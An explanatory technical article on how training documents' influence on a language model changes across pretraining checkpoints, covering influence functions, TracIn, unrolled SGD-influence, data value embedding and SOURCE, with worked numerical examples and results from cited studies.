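# How the influence of training documents changes across the checkpoints of a pretraining run

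## What does it mean for a document to be helpful at a checkpoint?

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. Pretraining is the long first phase of its training, in which an automatic procedure fits the function to a very large collection of documents. Data attribution means estimating how much each of those documents contributed to something the trained model does. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines a data attribution method as a function that gives every training example a real number, its importance to a chosen output of the model. Researchers use these numbers to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned examples, and choose training data.

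Most methods compute a document's influence score once, on the finished model. But a pretraining run has many thousands of steps, and the model changes at each one, so a document that helps a lot at step 1,000 may not help at all at step 100,000. A separate line of research therefore examines how influence changes over a run and whether a score from one point in training still holds at another.

The behaviour of a model depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, and is high when the words that actually come next had a low probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter goes up. A training step takes a batch of documents, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction. The rule that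 turns gradients into movements is the optimizer. In the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step is

θ_new = θ_old − η g

where θ stands for all the parameters, g for the batch's average gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of θ saved at one step. Large language models often go through their data just once, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out, so a typical document takes part in a single step of the whole run.

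### The gain from one step

Suppose the next step used one document alone. Write g_d for the document's gradient and g_t for the gradient of the target, the text whose loss is of interest (a test question, say, or a validation set). The step moves the parameters by −η g_d. If the step is short, the target's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement, so

drop in target loss ≈ η (g_t · g_d)

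The right-hand side contains the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive when the step that lowers the document's loss also lowers the target's, and negative when that step raises the target's loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both currently 0. Let the target's loss be ½[(a − 2)² + (b − 1)²] and the document's loss be ½[(a − 1)² + (b + 1)²]. The gradients at (0, 0) are (−2, −1) for the target and (−1, 1) for the document. Their dot product is (−2)(−1) + (−1)(1) = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that the target's loss will drop by 0.1. Training on the document for one step moves the parameters to (0.1, −0.1), where the target's loss is 2.41 instead of 2.5, a drop of 0.09. The 0.01 difference comes from the curvature of the target's loss, which the formula's straight-line approximation ignores.

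By a later checkpoint, other documents might have moved the same model to (1, −1). The document's loss is at its minimum there, so its gradient is (0, 0) and the dot product with any target's gradient is 0. Only the parameters have changed, not the document or the target.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Predicted and actual changes in loss at each step, measured on 100 test images, had a correlation of 0.978. Language models add two complications. First, a document shares its training step with the rest of the batch, so it contributes only a small fraction of the change in the model's parameters. Second, most large runs use the optimizer Adam instead of plain SGD. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida,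 Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) notes that under Adam the effect of an example also depends on quantities carried over from earlier batches, but uses the SGD formula to keep the calculation manageable, as does some other work.

The dot product needs only two gradients at one checkpoint, so it makes sense even for a text that was never in the training data, as Garima and colleagues suggest. It is also easy to test, since anyone with the checkpoint can take one more training step on the document and check the target again. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, did this with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In their test, being on the same subject as the target was a poor guide to being helpful. They compared documents picked by two gradient-based methods with documents whose internal representations resembled the target's. An AI judge rated the documents with similar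 representations as more relevant than one gradient method's picks (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale). After the extra step, though, the documents with similar representations scored only 0.144 for raising the probability of the target, against 0.546 for that method's picks and 0.986 for the other's.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

A document's current helpfulness is the effect it would have if the model trained on it now. People who ask whether a document "stays helpful" may instead mean its lasting effect, which is how much training on it at step 5,000, say, still changes the model at step 80,000. Or they may mean its total effect, which is the difference between the final model and the one the same run would have produced without the document in its data.

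These measures of helpfulness can give very different answers for the same document. Suppose a document gives the height of a lighthouse that no other document mentions, and the target is a question about that height. Suppose also that a single parameter c encodes the fact, no other document affects c, and the document and the target both have the loss ½(c − 1)². At the start, c is 0 and the target's loss is 0.5. One training step on the document with a learning rate of 1 takes c to 1 and the loss to 0. The gradient is then zero at every later checkpoint, so training on the document again would change nothing and its current helpfulness is zero. But repeating the run without the first step on the document leaves c at 0 and the loss at 0.5, so the lasting effect and the total effect are both 0.5 at every later checkpoint. Cleaning the corpus by deleting documents with no current helpfulness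 at the end of training would therefore remove the only source of the fact.

Conversely, if later updates overwrite what the model learned from a document, the document has almost no lasting effect, but training on it again would help a good deal.

If a document occurs once and everything else in the run stays the same, its total effect is its lasting effect at the last checkpoint. But Garima and colleagues observe that deleting one of several near-copies is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together matter, because the model learns the same thing from the rest. The lasting effects of the separate readings of a repeated document therefore need not add up to its total effect.

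The usual way to determine a document's total effect is leave-one-out, which means training once with the document and once without it, then comparing the losses. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates this with four chairs in a second-hand shop. Among three of them, height increases by 10 cm per kilogram of weight. The fourth is a small chair that weighs 3 kg and is 60 cm tall, and a line fitted to all four rises by only about 5 cm per kilogram. The predicted height of a 10 kg chair is 95 cm with the small chair in the data and 100 cm without it, and this 5 cm difference is the small chair's influence on the prediction.

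A document is helpful if training on it lowers the target's loss and removing it raises the loss. In what follows, helpful documents have positive scores, but published formulas differ in sign. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measure the change in loss when a document gets more weight, so a helpful document has a negative score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) use the same sign in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Wang and colleagues use both signs in one paper. Helpful documents have negative scores in their definition of ordinary leave-one-out and positive scores in their version for a single training step.

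### The classical influence function

Nobody can retrain a language model once per document. The influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning, replaces the retraining with a formula. Its derivation starts from a model whose parameters sit exactly at the minimum of the average loss over n documents, where the average gradient is zero. Give document d a little extra weight ε. That adds a push of ε g_d to the gradient, and the minimum shifts until the curvature of the loss cancels the push. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, so the shift is −ε H⁻¹ g_d. Removing the document amounts to setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the target's gradient gives

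rise in target loss on removal ≈ (1/n) g_t · H⁻¹ g_d

Apart from the scale factor, the only difference from the one-step dot product is H⁻¹, which can change the sign of the result. Suppose the gradients from the earlier example, (−2, −1) and (−1, 1), belong to a minimum where the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. H⁻¹ g_d is then (−0.1, 1), and its product with g_t is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, whereas the plain dot product was +1. The rest of the data strongly constrains the first parameter, so the document's helpful effect on it mostly disappears once training has settled again. The second parameter is less constrained, so more of the document's harmful effect on it remains.

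Koh and Liang assume that the parameters minimise the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Their predictions closely matched actual leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets these conditions. Neural networks do not meet them because, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*, training rarely runs to convergence and the loss surface is often flat or curved downwards in some directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adds that the best parameters are often not unique, in which case H may have no inverse. The common fix is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H so that an inverse exists. Lee and colleagues warn that damping is most needed at intermediate checkpoints, which are the ones of interest here.

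*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch between influence function estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them dominated in every task tested. First, the formula describes a restart from the trained parameters, whereas real retraining starts from scratch. Second, damping changes what the formula measures by penalising any move away from those parameters. Third, if the model had not converged, retraining mixes the effect of removing a document with the effect of training for longer. The other two parts, the errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question fairly accurately, namely how the model would change without the document if its predictions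 had to stay close to what they are now. The answer is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it applies only locally, to one set of parameters, and doesn't explain how the run reached them.

The same assumptions make the formula ignore data order. If training always ends at the one lowest point, the route there doesn't matter. Suppose one copy of a document appears at step 1,000 and another at step 140,000. The formula depends on the document only through g_d at the final parameters, where identical texts have identical gradients. As Wang and colleagues stress, the two copies therefore get the same score, even though the model was almost untrained at the first step and almost finished at the second. A dot product at a single checkpoint also scores the copies equally, which is correct because it concerns a step that hasn't happened yet. Equal scores are a defect when measuring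 the effect of a past step, and Wang and colleagues address this with trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops the document from one step and replays the rest of the same run.

The lighthouse example shows a different problem. At the end of training, the document's gradient is zero, so its influence score is zero, but its leave-one-out score is 0.5. The influence formula measures the effect of a tiny change in the document's weight, and c stays at 1 for any positive weight. Leave-one-out removes the document completely, which does change c.

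### How researchers check a score

Direct comparison with leave-one-out takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard trained small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones and computed leave-one-out scores twice, changing only the order of the data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares only their orderings, was 0.046. They take this as a reason to stop treating leave-one-out as a gold standard. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise hiding a tiny effect, since the classifiers were at least 95% accurate and removing one image in a thousand should have little effect. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but requires much more training. To measure the effect of removing 50 sequences from a training set of 1,024, Li and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 2,550 times, with 50 random seeds. The two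 attribution methods they tested reached average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects.

Removing many documents at once gives a larger signal. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each.
2. Predict each model's output on the target by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset.
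3. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average over targets.

Suppose documents A, B and C have scores 3, 1 and −1. The scores for the pairs AB, AC and BC add up to 4, 2 and 0, so AB should give the lowest loss and BC the highest. If retraining on each pair gives losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.2, AC and BC are in the wrong order and the LDS is 0.5. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice. Real LDS values can be low. With limited storage for gradients, the methods that Li and colleagues compared on GPT-2 scored between 0.05 and 0.21.

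An LDS tests total effects, because every model in it trains from start to finish on its subset. A method could do well on it and still be wrong about what a document would do at step 20,000. One extra training step at that point is a better test of that. In a different kind of test, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with a given grammatical construction, or all those bearing on a given fact, and confirmed by retraining that the model no longer learned it. They then checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores on the full model. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact itself.

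Studying influence over time requires a run whose intermediate states and data order are both public. The usual choice is a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, released for this sort of study in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version without near-duplicates. Each run used Adam and lasted 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, or about 300 billion tokens in all. That is a little less than one pass over the Pile and about one and a half over the smaller version, so many texts in the smaller version appeared in two steps. A tool released with the models reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs, bringing the total to ten random seeds at each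 of five sizes, so researchers can check whether a pattern comes from the data or from one particular run.

Every Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps. The model trains on more than a million sequences between consecutive later checkpoints, so for nearly all of the training data, the parameters the model had when it trained on a given sequence were not saved.

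## How does a document's effect change as later updates arrive?

Training on a document shifts the model's parameters slightly, so every later step starts from different parameters than it would have without the document. The document's effect on the final model depends on whether later steps shrink, preserve or enlarge that shift.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined this lasting effect precisely. They compare the real run with a counterfactual run that has the same initial parameters, the same learning rates and the same batches in the same order, but omits one training example's gradient without substituting another example. The difference between the two runs' parameters at any later step is the example's "SGD-influence". It is defined at every step and doesn't require training to have converged, which is the main assumption behind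 the classical influence function.

Wang and colleagues turn the difference in parameters into a score. Their trajectory-specific leave-one-out is the target's loss at the end of the counterfactual run minus its loss at the end of the real run, so a helpful document has a positive score. They drop the document from only one step, so a text the run uses twice gets two scores. Both runs share all their random choices, so differences in data order cannot add noise to the comparison. But the score describes only that one run, which Wang and colleagues see as an advantage for anyone who has to explain a particular deployed model.

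An exact score requires rerunning the rest of training for every document and step. Researchers therefore estimate the score by unrolling, which means following a small change at one step through all the later updates.

### The unrolled formula

Suppose document d takes part in step s, in a batch of B documents. The real run moves the parameters by −η_s/B times the document's gradient g_d, along with the rest of the batch. The counterfactual run lacks that movement. Right after step s, the gap between the runs (counterfactual minus real) is therefore

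gap = (η_s / B) g_d

At a later step k, both runs train on the same batch, but they calculate its gradient at slightly different parameters. The two gradients differ by about H_k times the gap, where H_k is the Hessian of that batch's loss. Each run then moves by −η_k times its own gradient, which gives

new gap ≈ gap − η_k H_k gap = (I − η_k H_k) gap

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind. At the final step T, the dot product of the gap with the target's gradient g_t gives the approximate difference in the target's loss:

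score ≈ (η_s / B) g_t · (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_(s+1) H_(s+1)) g_d

The formula uses the document's gradient at the step when the model trained on it and the target's gradient at the final model. If the document appears in the last step, there are no factors between these gradients, and the formula reduces to the one-step dot product. Otherwise, the score also depends on the Hessians of the later batches. Two copies of a document at different steps can therefore get different scores, whereas the classical influence function gives them the same score.

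Hara and colleagues evaluate the formula backward through training. They start with the target's gradient at the end of the run and, at each earlier step, multiply by that step's factor and take the dot product with the gradient of each example in the batch. One pass back through the run scores every training example for one target. To check the estimates, they ran the counterfactual training for each of 200 examples, on three small datasets of census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. For logistic regression, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects (Kendall's tau) was 0.93 to 0.95. For a tiny neural network, it was 0.75 on the census records, 0.45 on the newsgroup posts and 0.45 on the digits, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for Koh and Liang's influence function.

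### Fading, persisting and growing

The product of matrices is easier to understand one direction at a time. A Hessian has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies by a number. That number is the curvature in that direction. If the Hessian and the learning rate stayed the same throughout, each step would multiply the part of the gap along such a direction by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1:

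| Curvature h | Factor per step | Later steps | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 | about 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 1,000 | about 37% |
| −0.05 | 1.005 | 1,000 | about 147 times the original |

Where the loss on the later batches has positive curvature, the updates move both runs toward the same minimum, so the gap between them shrinks, quickly when the curvature is large and slowly when it is small. Where the curvature is negative, a small difference between the runs keeps growing.

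Most gradients have components along many directions, so a document's effect can shrink quickly over the first few steps and then fade slowly. Suppose half of the effect comes from the direction with curvature 2 and half from the one with curvature 0.01. After 10 steps, about 55% of the effect remains, nearly all of it in the low-curvature direction. After 1,000 steps, about 18% remains.

The same arithmetic connects the unrolled formula to the classical one. With curvature 2, adding up the effects a document would have if 0, 1, 2 and more steps followed it gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5, the inverse of the curvature. Wang and colleagues show that averaging the unrolled score over all the steps at which a document could have appeared leads to the classical influence function. Their result requires a long run, a constant learning rate, and parameters and a Hessian that are about the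 same at every step, and this last condition clearly fails in pretraining.

The negative curvature that would make the gap grow does occur in practice. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports that Hessians rescaled to account for the optimizer have negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. But for the gap to grow by a factor of 147, the curvature must stay negative in the same direction for 1,000 steps. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) compares ten random batches at one checkpoint and finds that their directions of most negative curvature are nearly at right angles to each other. A gap that grows on one batch would therefore probably meet different curvature on the next.

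Experiments show that a small difference early in training can greatly change the resulting network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks end up in separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change later in training did not have this effect. A constant growth factor would make the distance between the networks' parameters grow exponentially, but it did not grow that way. Removing an early document could presumably cause the same kind of divergence, and a formula that assumes a small gap between the networks would then no longer describe the result.

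The lighthouse example shows another weakness of the formula. Later batches have zero curvature in the direction of c, the parameter that encodes the height, so the factor is exactly 1 and the formula correctly preserves the gap to the end of the run. But by then the target's gradient is zero, so the unrolled score, like the classical one, is zero and wrongly predicts no effect on the loss. Language models have a milder form of this problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the usual loss on a word contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word. The gradient is therefore close to zero for words the model predicts with confidence. They replace the loss with one whose gradient lacks this factor.

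### Data value embedding

Hara and colleagues' backward pass needs the model's parameters at every step, and each new target needs another pass. For a language model with many thousands of steps and many possible targets, this takes a lot of storage and compute. Wang and colleagues rearrange the calculation. Only g_t in the unrolled formula depends on the target, so they calculate the rest once for each document and store it as a vector, called the document's data value embedding. This vector estimates how removing the document would change the final parameters. Scoring the document for any target then takes one dot product between the vector and the target's gradient.

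To calculate the embeddings, Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with a Gauss-Newton approximation, which needs only gradients. For a word to which the model gives probability p, the exact Hessian of the loss has two terms. One is the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. The other contains the second derivatives of p, and they drop it, arguing that p is often close to linear in the parameters near their current values. To multiply a vector v by the approximate Hessian of a batch, they multiply each document's gradient g_z by the dot product g_z · v and add up the results.

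With this approximation, the embedding e_d of a document follows from those of the documents that come later:

e_d = η_s [ g_d − sum over later documents z of (g_z · g_d) e_z ]

(The batch size is now part of η_s.) The calculation runs backwards through training:

1. For the last batch, each embedding is just the learning rate times the document's gradient.
2. A running matrix M collects, for every document already processed, the product of its embedding and its gradient.
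3. For the batch before, each embedding is η_s (g_d − M g_d). Add these documents to M and go back another step.

A matrix with a row and a column for every parameter would be far too large, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and treat the layers as independent. In their language models, they compress each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers. They save the compressed gradients during training so they don't have to recalculate them. For a model with 410 million parameters, their method processed 668 documents per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the classical influence function.

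The Gauss-Newton approximation never assigns negative curvature to a direction, because it computes the curvature as a sum of squares. The estimated gap therefore cannot grow unless the learning rate is too large for the curvature. Data value embedding thus rules out the third row of the table by construction, so its scores are not evidence that documents' effects only fade.

Another technique, influence checkpointing, follows one document's effect through the run. Suppose there are checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and the document appears at step 5,000. The backward calculation runs separately within each interval, which also lets several machines share the work. For the first interval, it gives the document's embedding at step 10,000. For each later interval, the method stores the product of that interval's factors (I − η_k H_k). Multiplying the embedding by the stored matrix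 for steps 10,000 to 20,000 gives the embedding at step 20,000, and multiplying that by the next matrix gives the embedding at step 30,000. At each checkpoint, the dot product of the embedding and the target's gradient gives a score. The scores vary across checkpoints with how much of the document's shift remains and how sensitive the target's loss is to that shift.

### Redundancy and forgetting

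The formula for e_d subtracts an amount for every later document whose gradient overlaps with the earlier document's. Suppose a document's gradient is (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.1 and the next step uses an exact copy, also with gradient (1, 0). The copy's embedding is (0.1, 0), and the copy reduces the earlier document's embedding from (0.1, 0) to (0.09, 0). If the gradients stayed the same, ten copies would leave about 35% of the original effect and twenty about 12%. A later document with gradient (0, 1) would leave the earlier document's embedding unchanged.

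Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with an early document about quantum computing. Its effect on the final model lasts if few later documents cover the same subject, but is small if many do, because the model would have learned the material from them anyway.

An early document that states a fact may have almost no lasting effect because twenty later documents repeat the fact, or because later training on other subjects has destroyed what the model learned from it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The final model's loss on the fact is low in the first case and high in the second.

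Wang and colleagues argue that the scores reflect redundancy, since they fall most when later data are similar. This is reasonable, but distinguishing redundancy from overwriting requires checking the loss as well as the score. A later document whose gradient points in the opposite direction, (−1, 0) in the example, lowers the score as much as a copy would, because the two minus signs cancel. A text that gives a different height for the same lighthouse might have such a gradient. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with forgetting before they distinguish the two.

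To test the effect of redundancy, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. They then checked how many of those documents received the highest scores. When they raised the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that the TRAK method found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. For EK-FAC, an approximation of the classical influence function, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45. This fits the idea that each of many similar documents matters less. But Yu and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the methods, which average over all the words of a document and so obscure the few that state the fact. Their modified loss, which scores only the most relevant words, recovered many of the missing documents. The experiment also examined only finished models, so it does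 not show that an early document loses its effect as later ones arrive.

### Three phases in a training run

Wang and colleagues applied data value embedding to a new training run of Pythia-410M (410 million parameters) on 1% of the Pile. They used batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each step covered less than a hundredth of the text in a step of the original Pythia runs. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then gradually fell. They estimated each document's effect on the final model's loss on the Pile's validation set and averaged the scores within each batch.

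The averages fell into three phases. Documents from a brief period at the start, while the loss was dropping fast, had very high scores. A long stretch of low scores followed, which Wang and colleagues call the "low-impact basin". Scores then rose gradually until the end of the run, so later documents tended to matter more. Wang and colleagues also used the phases to decide when careful data selection is worthwhile.

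To see how the phases arise, the researchers grouped documents by when the model trained on them and tracked each group's average influence score across checkpoints. Documents from the start of the run lost a large part of their influence as training went on, but their final scores were still higher than those of later documents. Scores for documents from the basin declined more gradually and eventually fell below those for documents from the end of the run.

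Their explanation rests on the size of the gradients. Gradients are large at the start, so each document moves the parameters a long way. The gradients then shrink rapidly. In the Gauss-Newton approximation, curvature consists of squared gradients, so smaller gradients also mean that later steps erase less of the early documents' effect. After about step 2,000 the gradients shrink much more slowly. A document from step 5,000 then shifts the parameters about as much as one from the end of the run, but many more steps follow it and reduce that shift. On this account, the final rise occurs because the effects of late documents have had less time to fade, not because the model learns more from them.

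To compare batches fairly, Wang and colleagues divide each batch's scores by its learning rate. The curve therefore shows the effect per unit of learning rate. Near the end of the run, where the learning rate is low, the actual effect of removing a document is smaller than the curve suggests.

The three phases appeared again when they trained GPT-2 from scratch, on 1% of the Pile and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they started from an already pretrained GPT-2, the final rise was missing on the Pile but appeared on WikiText-103. They think it probably appeared there because three passes over a small dataset led to overfitting. The late rise therefore does not occur in every training run. A different measure also gives a different pattern. Nishida and colleagues score examples by how far they move the parameters towards their final values, and find the highest average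 score around step 40,000 of a 143,000-step Pythia run.

A training document's influence can fade so much that a less similar document outranks it. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, trained for three passes over WikiText-103. Their target text was identical to a training passage about a military video game. After the first pass, a passage about the history of war ranked above the identical copy, though the copy ranked first after the second and third passes. Wang and colleagues explain that the copy had appeared during the low-impact basin of the first pass, so later training had weakened its effect. This is only one example, and both passages are about war.

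### How accurate are the scores?

Wang and colleagues compared their scores with exact trajectory-specific leave-one-out on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small network with plain SGD, then retrained it without each of 100 randomly chosen images in turn, keeping the batch order the same. They left the image out of either the last pass over the data or every pass. The scores correlated strongly with the true effects in both cases, while the classical influence function showed almost no correlation after ten passes. For a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, the rank correlation was 0.818 when they removed the image from only the last pass and 0.682 when they removed it from all ten.

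*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) includes an outside comparison with leave-one-out retraining, using models trained for 20 passes. Data value embedding reached a correlation of 0.629 under SGD and 0.633 under Adam. The SGD-influence method, which needs more computing resources, reached 0.665 and 0.681, so the shortcuts in data value embedding seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. The classical influence function reached 0.328 and 0.357.

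The results are encouraging, but the MNIST test is much easier than scoring documents across a pretraining run. Removing an image from the last pass leaves few steps over which its effect can change. The test also used full gradients, without the random projections that the language models required, and trained the networks with plain SGD, the optimizer that the formula describes.

Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW but scored the documents as if they had used SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. The first average carries a document's gradient into later updates. The second sets the size of each parameter's steps, so removing a document also changes how far the model moves in response to other documents. The unrolled formula leaves out both effects because it treats a document as acting only through the shift it causes in its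 own step.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch reduces the accuracy of the scores. They derived a version of the backward calculation that tracks how removing a document changes AdamW's two running averages as well as the parameters. On a pretrained GPT-2 that they trained further on Wikipedia text, the SGD formula's scores had a rank correlation of 0.432 with exact trajectory-specific leave-one-out, and the corrected version's scores reached 0.825. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised the correlation from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but from 0.156 to only 0.276 at the highest.

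The shape of the three-phase curve could still be right, since averaging over a batch cancels some of the errors in individual scores. But Deng and colleagues also found that the error grows with the number of training steps remaining. The scores of the earliest documents, which make up the high start of the curve, are therefore the least certain.

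## How can influence be tracked from saved checkpoints?

The unrolled formula contains a product with one factor, (I − η_k H_k), for every training step after the one that used the document. Calculating it exactly requires the model's parameters at all of those steps, but most runs save only a few dozen or a few hundred checkpoints. Methods for tracking influence differ mainly in how they handle the product. TracIn leaves it out, SOURCE approximates it over long stretches of training, Dynamic Influence Tracker follows it to two chosen steps, and MAGIC reruns the missing steps to calculate it exactly. Data value embedding builds it from compressed gradients saved during training. The choice affects how much computation is needed and which meaning of "helpful" the score has.

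### TracIn

Garima and colleagues begin with the simple case where each training step uses one document. They credit that document with the drop in the target's loss during the step. Suppose three steps, on documents A, B and A, take the loss from 3.0 to 2.6, then to 2.7, then to 2.1. Document A gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and B gets −0.1. The credits always add up to the total drop, which is 0.9 here.

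This requires knowing the target during training, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's drop among its documents. TracIn therefore estimates each document's share with the one-step dot product:

TracIn score = sum, over the steps s that use the document, of (η_s / B) g_t · g_d

Both gradients come from step s, whereas the unrolled formula takes the target's gradient from the final model. Each term therefore measures how much the document helped when it was used. If later updates erase 89% of the effect, as in the high-curvature example above, the document's score still includes the full effect.

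The practical version, TracInCP, replaces the steps with checkpoints:

TracInCP score = sum over checkpoints i of η_i (g_t · g_d at checkpoint i)

The derivation of the checkpoint sum assumes that every document appears exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant in between. It approximates the parameters at each appearance with those saved at the next checkpoint. These assumptions suit an image classifier with a checkpoint after every pass over the data, but not a language model trained on most documents only once. If a document is used once, at most one of the 154 terms in a sum over all Pythia checkpoints corresponds to the step that used it.

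Garima and colleagues also give the formula a counterfactual reading, which suits pretraining better. In this reading, the formula estimates how much training on the document would have helped the model at each checkpoint, and the score is the sum of these estimates.

In the lighthouse example, the exact credit for the document's only step is 0.5, the whole drop in loss. The unrolled formula misses this credit. TracInCP also gives zero unless its sum includes a checkpoint from before the model learned the fact, because the document's gradient is zero at every checkpoint after that step.

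The choice of checkpoints therefore matters. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, since gradients are small once the loss flattens. Checkpoints from periods of rapid improvement were more informative than evenly spaced ones. In another test, they changed 10% of the labels in a set of photographs, then ranked the photographs to find the wrong labels. Using the 30th checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while using the 150th put more trucks there, probably because the model learned the classes at different times.

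Karthikeyan K and Søgaard argue that the drop in loss from training on a document depends as much on the model's state at that moment as on the document, so the document should not get all the credit. If two documents are near-copies, the first one used in training may get most of the credit, and reversing their order would give that credit to the other. They define influence relative to a given model state and recommend averaging it over the states that training is likely to produce. TracInCP is already a rough average of this kind, although its states all come from one run.

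Experiments with reordered digit images support the point about order. Between runs, the exact step-by-step credits had a rank correlation of 0.432, while the TracInCP scores had one of 0.954. TracInCP is therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Averaging over the order is sensible for someone choosing data for a future run, because the order is noise for that purpose, but someone who wants to know what a document at step 5,000 did to one particular model needs to take the order into account.

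### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keep the product but simplify it. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate, the average curvature and the document's average gradient as constant within each one. Over a segment of K steps, the product of K factors becomes a single matrix exponential:

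(I − ηH)^K ≈ exp(−ηKH)

Along a direction with curvature h, an entire segment therefore multiplies the gap between the two runs by exp(−ηKh). This handles the segments after the one that contains the document. Within the document's own segment, SOURCE does not need to know the exact step. It averages over all the steps at which the document could have appeared, which multiplies the document's gradient along that direction by

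(1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h

With a learning rate of 0.1 and segments of 100 steps, ηK is 10. For a curvature of 2, the second expression is 0.5, the same as the inverse curvature in the classical influence function, and another segment removes almost all of the effect. For a curvature of 0.01, the second expression is about 9.5, far below the inverse curvature of 100, and about 90% of the effect survives another segment. The classical value is larger because it applies after training has converged in this direction, which takes much longer than 100 steps.

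The second expression behaves much like 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which is the classical formula with damping. SOURCE thus provides a justification for the damping constant λ, which researchers otherwise have to tune by hand, and shows that it should be larger when training is shorter.

For a document in the first of two segments, the complete score is

score ≈ (1/N) g_t · exp(−η₂K₂H₂) (I − exp(−η₁K₁H₁)) H₁⁻¹ g_d

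where N is the number of documents in the first segment, g_t comes from the final model and g_d is the document's average gradient over the first segment's checkpoints. The score estimates a total effect, averaged over possible data orders. Two copies of a document get the same score if they fall in the same segment and usually different scores if they don't.

Most experiments used six checkpoints in three segments. SOURCE calculates gradients and approximate curvature at each checkpoint, so it takes about six times as much computation as the classical influence function with the same curvature approximation (EK-FAC). Averaging the parameters within each segment beforehand reduces this to three times. EK-FAC excludes negative curvature, so SOURCE, like data value embedding, cannot represent an effect that grows.

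SOURCE has the clearest advantage where the assumptions behind the classical influence function fail. In one test, training stopped after only three passes over the data. SOURCE predicted the effects of removing data best, and TracIn did better than the classical influence function. In another test, a model first learned digits rotated by several angles and then digits rotated by a different angle. SOURCE could estimate how the first-stage images affected the final model, while the classical influence function had to treat both stages as one dataset.

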